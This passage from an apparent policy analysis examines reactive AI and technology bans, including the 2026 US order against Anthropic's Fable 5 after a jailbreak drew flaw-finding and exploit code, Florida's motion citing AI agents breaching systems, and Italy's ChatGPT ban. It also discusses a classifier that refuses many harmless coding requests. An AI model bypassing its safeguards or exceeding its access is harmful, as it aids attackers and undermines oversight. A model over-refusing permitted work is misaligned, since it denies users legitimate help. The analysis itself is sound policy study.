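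Later evidence is no more reassuring. The nude video the claimant showed the Amsterdam court in March was more explicit than anything Reuters had requested, and it also came from a country that had not blocked the chatbot. When Reuters published its results, the investigations in Europe were still at an early stage. The European Commission had opened its inquiry into X on 26 January, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, was treating its own as "a matter of the highest priority".

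### How much the blocks caused

The timing suggests that the blocks played only a modest part in the new restrictions. xAI had already limited image generation to paying subscribers when Indonesia imposed its block. X had announced its curbs on public posts by the time Reuters tested them in mid-January, so the Philippine block, which began on 16 January, is very unlikely to have caused them. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came just before that announcement and may have contributed to it. But X also faced inquiries and criticism from many larger markets at the time, and the curbs applied in the United States and Britain too.

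The assurances that X gave each government are easier to link to the blocks, because X had a specific reason to give them. It is still unknown whether the assurances led to any filter that users elsewhere did not already have.

A researcher could have tested this with little effort by sending the same 50 prompts on the same day from Kuala Lumpur, London and a country neighbouring Malaysia that had similar laws but left Grok online. Suppose Grok had complied with 35 prompts in London, 15 in the neighbouring country and 10 in Kuala Lumpur. The gap between London and the neighbouring country would suggest that X was adjusting its filters to local law. Only the remaining gap of five prompts could plausibly be the effect of the block, and a difference that small might be chance.

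Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the filters lasted. All three governments were well placed to do this, since they had technical staff and had promised continued monitoring. Publishing the results would also have helped them, because a low failure rate would have justified the block and a high one would have given them grounds to reimpose it.

### Florida's request to restrict ChatGPT

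The latest attempt to restrict a chatbot this way began on 1 June 2026, when Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

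On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the lawsuit continues. The motion relies heavily on incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and one agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

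The motion also uses Altman's public remarks about slowing AI development to argue that OpenAI has in effect asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request, according to *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

Florida wants much more than Italy did. The injunction Florida wants would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and would keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. OpenAI would also need parental consent before collecting data from children under 13, and could not make misleading statements about safety. The injunction would restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I", and forbid it from prolonging conversations just to keep people engaged.

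Independent guardrails would address a weakness of the Grok settlements, in which governments largely accepted the company's account of its own product. Under Florida's proposal, a third party would have to approve the safeguards before OpenAI built the model. This is also the most ambitious demand, because OpenAI develops one set of models for the whole world, so a Florida state court would be deciding what people in other states and countries could use.

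The other demands have less to do with the incidents in the motion. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT would respond to the complaints about children in the original lawsuit, which Florida filed before most of the agent incidents became public, but it would not stop an agent from breaking into a government website. OpenAI can also point to its age prediction tool and its version for teenagers, which both predate Uthmeier's motion. The court would have to judge whether they work, a question that regulators in Italy and Southeast Asia mostly left until after the chatbot had returned.

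Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the motion as still under deliberation. Scribner suggests that if the court grants it, OpenAI could change ChatGPT across the United States, make a restricted version for Florida or withdraw some services from the state. The company could also challenge the restrictions, and federal law might override some of them.

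## Whether the ban addressed the danger: the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

A ban can get a developer to make changes and still do little about the danger that prompted it. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models is a useful case because the company, government officials and outside experts gave conflicting assessments of how serious the trigger was.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. Someone using a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards, might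 therefore get some of Mythos's abilities from Fable.

### From release to return

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

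Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The order, from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at about 5.30 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national's access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

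On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, but his letter did not mention Fable (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order for both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

### What worried the government

On 13 June, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, published the administration's case, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. He considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon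 serious almost by definition, and added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Officials also had a reason to treat Fable differently from its competitors. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, a jailbreak matters more when the model is more capable, so two companies whose safeguards are equally easy to bypass could deserve different treatment.

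Besides the Amazon report, there was a warning from Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. He wrote on 9 June that his team had needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of a malicious task. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, but could not establish whether the team's work had influenced the order.

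A third worry, which had little to do with jailbreaks, was Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

### The test of added danger

Whether a ban addressed a danger depends on what people could do with the banned product that they could not do with the products still available. Suppose an attacker has a 32 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in a company's software with a jailbroken Fable, and a 30 per cent chance with other models. Removing Fable then lowers the attacker's chance by 2 percentage points. If the other models offered only a 5 per cent chance, removing Fable would lower the attacker's chance by 27 points. The ban does far more good in the second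 case, although Fable is equally dangerous in both.

Anthropic says its case was like the first. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) quotes an earlier company statement that described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

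Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and came to a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was judging the research itself, not Anthropic's summary of it.

This result still calls for caution because Anthropic had much to gain from it, and the company's announcement gives no success rates for the other models. Confirming a flaw is also easier than discovering it, so a fair test would require the weaker models to find the flaw without being told where to look.

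A more important gap is that Amazon's examples show that the technique can get past one of Fable's defences, but not how much it could do beyond that. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Researchers could check this by trying it on difficult flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, and seeing whether Fable's other defences stopped it.

Anthropic's later description of its safeguards is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. Anthropic lists developing exploits among the "high-risk" activities that Fable should refuse, so the exploit demonstration seems to be a real failure of the safeguards. The failure may have been harmless, since a much smaller model could write the same code.

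### What officials could have known on 12 June

Most of this evidence arrived too late to guide the original decision. Anthropic tested the other models during the two weeks after the order. Its executives told officials on 12 June that other models could do the same, but this was then an unproven claim from the company that stood to lose most. Officials had to weigh it against a report from one of Anthropic's own investors, calls from other companies and the British results. Anyone who saw even a modest chance that Mythos's abilities were open to the public could reasonably have wanted Fable offline for the weekend.

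But the claim was fairly easy to check. Anyone with Amazon's prompts could have tried them on GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. The Commerce Department had suitable staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. A first comparison would probably have taken days. The order is therefore easier to defend for its first few days than for the full eighteen days it lasted.

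One problem was that nobody was responsible for making the comparison. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, said on 26 June that the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute. It recommended a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. It also noted that British testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. That did not lead to a similar order. Officials could argue that GPT-5.5 was less capable, but to rely on that argument they needed evidence that the Fable jailbreak had unlocked something GPT-5.5 could not do.

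Some observers suspected another motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Sacks denied any connection. The government could have let outsiders judge its motive by publishing its reasons.

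### A rule about nationality

Even if the jailbreak was serious, barring foreigners was an odd way to deal with it. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and the order as written left Americans free to keep using Fable. It protected against domestic attackers only because Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. Officials had asked for that shutdown the same afternoon, so they may have chosen export controls as the quickest way to get it.

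The order suited the reported worry about China somewhat better, since export rules exist to keep technology from particular countries. But it covered far more people than that worry required. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, yet barred nearly all foreign nationals. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model, because the user never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

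The ban shut out many people who used the models for protection. According to SiliconANGLE, British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was obstructing defensive work. The test of added danger should also count what these defenders lost. If attackers could find the same flaws with other models, so could defenders, and neither side lost much when Fable was banned. Mythos is different because its users were vetted defenders who had no equal substitute.

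The partial relief of 26 June matched the risk better. It restored Mythos, the less restricted model, to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had by then examined "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. For these users, the government now based access on trust rather than nationality.

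### The filter that brought Fable back

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations of the technique or unrelated jailbreaks. Both Anthropic and CNAS think it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

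Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. It did this to create what it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic considers Amazon's jailbreak an example of this. The new classifier refuses still more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging. For example, if developers sent a million coding requests a day and 100 of them used the banned technique, a classifier that stopped 99 of those and wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of the rest would refuse about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable was more restricted than before.

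When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, an attacker loses almost nothing when a request is blocked, and the main condition for ending the ban did very little for safety. If it is wrong, and Fable could do things with this technique that Opus cannot, then the classifier reduced a real danger and officials were right to insist on one. Anthropic cannot easily claim both that the jailbreak was trivial and that blocking it made the public much safer.

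CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards, which was an improvement on the Grok settlements, where governments relied largely on the company's assurances. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both the old and the new versions "extraordinarily strong", though this is the company's account of their opinion. Praise for the old version is awkward for the government, which had thought those safeguards too weak, but safeguards that are strong overall can still have a specific weakness.

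Fable also did well in an outside test. On 29 July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The test came after the new classifier, so it cannot show how secure Fable was in June. But it suggests that weak safeguards were a problem across the industry, which an order against one company could not solve.

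### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed on how to measure how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It uses four criteria to rate a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

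| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other models or tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
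| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted researcher keeps | Already public |

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero overall, whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Added danger can therefore shrink during a ban, as competitors release better models.

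By this rule, Amazon's jailbreak would also score zero if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic helped write the scale, which supports its own defence. But a different four-part test, which CNAS proposed before the order ended, also gives a low rating to a jailbreak that unlocks only what people can already get. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the CNAS test also considers whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The British results would have rated higher on that criterion than on a test of single answers.

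A weakness of the zero rule is that a score depends on what the researchers happened to try, so someone who demonstrates a powerful technique on an easy flaw could receive a zero. Assessors can raise such a score, but only if they investigate further, and a developer grading its own product has little reason to do so. CNAS would give that job to government agencies.

### What remained by late 2026

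The industry had not settled on a scale by November. On the 10th, Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was proposing a rating system modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's, so the idea had at least spread beyond one company. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal circulated the same month, still said that AI had no common hazard scale and no agreed safeguards for each level of risk.

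Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the company had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The letter of 30 June cited commitments to report security risks and malicious activity and to agree on how to release future models. Baran reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. That gave the promises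 some force, but only against Anthropic. The company itself called for regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers.

The White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it included a comparison with other models, which officials had lacked in June.

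The government's influence over releases soon extended to OpenAI. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, with a wider release in July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls this a government-mandated preview. The preview may have had other causes, since an executive order on advanced AI dates from 2 June, before the Fable dispute. But one person familiar with the Fable order had already told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

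## Whether use stopped or moved elsewhere

A ban prevents harm only if people stop doing the harmful thing, and they often have other ways to do it. They can still reach the banned product, for example with a VPN (virtual private network), which can make a computer in Rome appear to be in Paris. They can get another organisation to do the banned task, as when police ask a neighbouring force to run a face search. They can also switch to a competitor's product.

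### The arithmetic of displacement

The invented product described earlier does 100 units of harm and 120 units of benefit a week. A four-week ban that stopped all use would prevent 400 units of harm and deprive users of 480 units of benefit. If 60 per cent of the use continues by another route, 240 units of harm remain, so the ban prevents only 160. Users lose 192 units of benefit instead of 480.

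The displaced use may also be more dangerous than the original. A smaller competitor may have weaker filters, or a free VPN may collect data about its users. If the displaced use is 50% riskier, the remaining harm rises from 240 units to 360. The ban then prevents only 40 units of harm, and users still lose 192.

The share of harm that a ban prevents is 1 − (*s* × *r*), where *s* is the share of use that continues and *r* is the ratio of its risk to that of the original use. If *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 1.5, the ban prevents a tenth of the harm. The ban increases harm if *s* × *r* is more than 1, which at *r* = 1.5 means that more than two-thirds of the use continues.

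| What happens during the four weeks | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use stops | 400 | 480 | −80 |
| 60% continues, equally risky | 160 | 192 | −32 |
| 60% continues, half as risky again | 40 | 192 | −152 |
| 80% continues, half as risky again | −80 | 96 | −176 |
| 60% continues, a fifth as risky | 352 | 192 | +160 |

Displacement can be good, as the last row shows. A Grok user who switched to ChatGPT or Gemini, both of which refused all of Reuters' requests for sexualised images, would have kept most of Grok's benefits but lost its undressing function.

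These figures leave out any safeguards a ban secures for later, which displacement can also affect. A subscriber who gets around a ban with a VPN may still be paying the developer. In the earlier example, a $5 million fix was cheaper for the company than 50 days offline. If 60 per cent of its revenue continued, the company could hold out for 125 days. Users who leave for a competitor put more pressure on the developer than those who use a VPN, because it loses all the revenue from them and may not win them back.

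### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Researchers have studied Italy's four-week suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 more closely than most bans because many programmers work publicly on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that records the time and account name for each change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records for a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, where ChatGPT stayed online.

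The study's main measure was whether a user published a release, a packaged version of a program that other people can install. Among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release roughly halved on the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban, falling 1.2 percentage points from its usual level of about 2.4 per cent. Over the next three working days, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

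That figure is large but imprecise, because releases are rare. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to a fall of about nine-tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in total activity, in code contributions or in a broader measure of output. They also found no significant change among users who listed no organisation. A programmer can also put off a release for two days without doing any less work.

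They attribute the quick recovery to Italians finding ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 percentage points higher than an estimate based on other EU countries, and over the week they averaged 20.6 points higher. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so the number of people who searched can't be determined from these figures, and some who did may never have installed a VPN. Data on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, measure behaviour more directly. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 per cent, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

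### Two later studies of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper a year later with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no significant overall change in output. The halving of releases no longer appears among its main results. Italians did close fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. But less experienced users became more productive, and projects accepted more of these users' proposed changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners had trouble noticing.

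Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found almost the reverse. They counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes over 16 weeks, and estimated that the ban reduced this output by 6.4 per cent. The estimated fall was 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
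|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after, then three more | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Chance of a release | Chance of any output in a day | Number of contributions in a week |
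| Overall effect | About −50% for two days, only for users with an organisation | Not significant | −6.4% |
| Newer users | Not significant | About +10% for two days | −15.2% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and for how long. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software development takes weeks of design, coding and testing, so a comparison of a few days can miss slower effects. This is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own weekly estimates show the largest fall, 7.9 per cent, in the first week of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second study covers four working days of that week and finds no significant change.

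The two teams also chose different comparison countries and different users. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italians with foreign programmers who had similar records. They also defined novices more narrowly than Kreitmeir and Raschky, who counted anyone with an account from 2017 or later as less experienced. These differences don't obviously explain why beginners gained from the ban in one study and lost in the other. The safest reading seems to be that the ban's effect on programmers' output was small on average and remains unsettled for beginners.

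A more basic problem in judging displacement is that nobody observed who was using ChatGPT. If an Italian programmer's output stayed the same, she may have kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, or it may not have been helping her much. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out workarounds by repeating their analysis for the first week alone, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet. The results were similar. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day of that week, so their assumption looks weak.

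The teams disagree about whether Italians could use other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and they are probably right, since they give specific launch dates. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. Bonabi and colleagues tested for a switch to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and 8.5 per cent in the others, which they interpret as no meaningful difference. A partial switch would produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

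GitHub users are also unusual in that most of them know what a VPN is, although Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. The ban was probably more effective among Italians who had only heard of ChatGPT on the news. It offered little protection to Italians who used a VPN to get around it, because OpenAI still received their conversations and the VPN's operator now handled their traffic too.

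A similar ban in 2026 would probably lead to more switching than Italy saw, because people who lose access to one leading chatbot now have several close competitors to choose from.

### Face searches by another agency

Some city bans on facial recognition let police use another agency's searches. Pittsburgh's September 2020 ban exempts technology "regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, told his colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition."

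The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 such bans and found six cities where officials thought police could still receive face search results. The officials disagreed about who could supply those results. Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, accepted results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses, while a police spokesman in Madison said officers could use results from businesses. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, believed her officers could use both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU thought she had misread the law, because it forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including an officer's time.

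A face search can happen without anyone clearly asking for it, as one did in San Francisco in 2020. Police sent out a bulletin with a photo of someone suspected of firing a gun, asking for help identifying them. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photo through its face recognition software and replied with a name. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request and that San Francisco's ban does not apply to it. The police department said several officers had already recognised the suspect, and that it would not be able to use such identifications in future.

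San Francisco's police asked other agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the city banned the technology, and Austin's police received at least 13 after their city's ban. Critics of the bans can cite these searches as evidence that the police ignored the law, though supporters can answer that 13 is very few for Austin, a city of nearly a million people.

Whether 13 searches is a lot depends on how many Austin's police would have run without the ban. At New York's rate per resident between 2016 and 2019, Austin would have had at least 600 a year, and the ban would have prevented about 99 per cent of them. New York may be a poor guide, because its police could be unusually keen on the technology. But even if Austin would have run only 20 searches a year, the fall would still be more than 80 per cent, assuming the 13 known searches took place over four years. Boston's police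 were not using the technology before the ban, so any search run for them since then would be an increase, though perhaps a smaller one than the city would have seen without a ban.

The known searches are also a minimum. A count of requests for face searches could easily miss a case like San Francisco's, where the bulletin asked only for help identifying someone. Police may leave the search out of their reports, as they did in Jacksonville, Florida, after using one to identify a man who had sold $50 worth of cocaine. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that even police can find it hard to track where a tip came from. Still, Austin's count would have to be missing dozens of searches before the ban looked ineffective, even on the cautious assumption of 20 a year.

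The small counts are therefore more consistent with a large fall in use than with a failed ban, at least in cities whose police would otherwise have searched regularly. Each breach is still serious for the person whose face is searched and for residents who were told it would not happen, but a city can have a compliance problem and still run far fewer searches. Asking another agency to search also takes some effort, so officers may do it only in more serious cases, which would preserve some of the ban's benefit.

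New Orleans is a worse case. Stanley of the ACLU reported in 2026 that police there were still using live facial recognition from Project NOLA, a private camera network. They regularly got around the city's law, and this arrangement may be riskier than what most departments do.

The reason is the number of comparisons. Suppose a live camera sees 10,000 people a day and software checks each one against a list of 100 wanted people, making a million comparisons. At the earlier example's error rate of one in 100,000, police would get ten false alerts a day from a single camera. One search of a million arrest photos would also produce ten, but an officer runs that search only when there is a crime to investigate.

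A council can forbid its officers to act on alerts from a private camera network, but the owner can keep the cameras running unless the law also covers private use. When Portland was considering such a law, Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, and the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could give police face recognition evidence after robberies. The bankers' request suggests that businesses could easily have run searches for the police that the police were no longer allowed to run themselves.

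### Chinese users who lost their AI companions

In July 2026 several of China's largest technology companies withdrew AI companions, which are customised chatbots that play a partner, a friend or a dead relative. ByteDance and Alibaba announced on 3 July that they would remove customised chatbots from Doubao and Qwen. The two apps have about 500 million monthly users combined, but many of those users never had a companion. 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026) identifies the direct cause as a national regulation on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July.

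This is a doubtful example of a reactive ban, because no single incident seems to have prompted the regulation. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) gives emotional dependency as the growing risk and names no event. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, mentions media reports that "extreme" incidents had made regulation more urgent, but does not say which ones. A researcher interviewed in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) refers to suicides around the world. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), AI governance expert Yolanda Ma pointed to suicides in the United States and said China tends to regulate before problems arise. The withdrawals are still useful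 evidence of what users do when a popular product disappears at less than two weeks' notice.

The regulation forbids virtual partners for minors and emotional manipulation of any user, and requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use. When a user seems inclined to self-harm, a person has to take over the conversation. The regulation did not require companies to remove companions for adults, but they did so because it was the easiest way to avoid a violation. Users can coax almost any customised chatbot into acting as a companion, 虎嗅网 explains, which makes a general-purpose app with hundreds of millions of users very hard to supervise.

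ByteDance gave Doubao's users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, but their chat histories would not transfer. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old conversations to other apps. One woman, who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a chatbot based on her former boyfriend, moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid to build another version on a different platform. She told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Other users uninstalled the apps in protest.

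Companies expected users to move. 钛媒体 asked in the headline of *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* which small companies were profiting from the shutdown. In September, 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, reported that companion services had become a new area of growth in China's AI app market. That growth is consistent with users moving from Doubao, but it may have come from people who had never used it. The last published count of customised chatbots on Doubao, more than 8 million, dates from May 2024.

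It is also unclear whether the new services are more or less dangerous than the old ones. A dedicated app such as Maoxiang could well be safer, because its developers can design age checks and reminders for one purpose. Lawyers quoted by 虎嗅网 thought using a separate app was the best way to comply. But the same article describes earlier Chinese companion apps that let users skip teen mode with one tap and charged them to unlock intimate scenes. A teenager who moved from Doubao to an app like that would be worse off.

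Some of the harm may have moved abroad. Many Chinese developers of companion apps now focus on foreign customers, mainly in Europe and North America, and much of what they sell contains material that China does not allow. The regulation is only one reason, because high computing costs and users' reluctance to pay had already made the Chinese market difficult. A regulator that counted only users in China would miss this shift, just as a country that restricts an experiment may not notice when researchers carry it out elsewhere.

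ByteDance presumably knows how many characters users transferred from Doubao to Maoxiang before the October deadline. Dividing that number by the total on Doubao in early July would give a rough minimum for the share that users kept after the withdrawal. No one has published even a rough minimum like this for ChatGPT in Italy or Grok in Indonesia.

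## Whether pauses in biological research left lasting oversight

Since 1974, scientists and governments have paused several kinds of biological research until they could agree on rules. Most of these pauses ended long ago, so there has been time to see which safeguards lasted. Research pauses also meet less public resistance than chatbot bans. Users complain on the first day that a chatbot goes offline, but an authority can pause research for years without much protest because few people outside a laboratory notice when an experiment stops.

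### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped and settled in people's guts. Berg postponed the experiment.

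In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment and to think carefully before starting a third. Nobody had fallen ill, so the pause was precautionary, and the signatories had no power to enforce it. As a way to end it, they asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to form a committee that would assess the risks and draft guidelines. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year.

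NIH formed the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed special facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on these principles and required its grantees to follow them.

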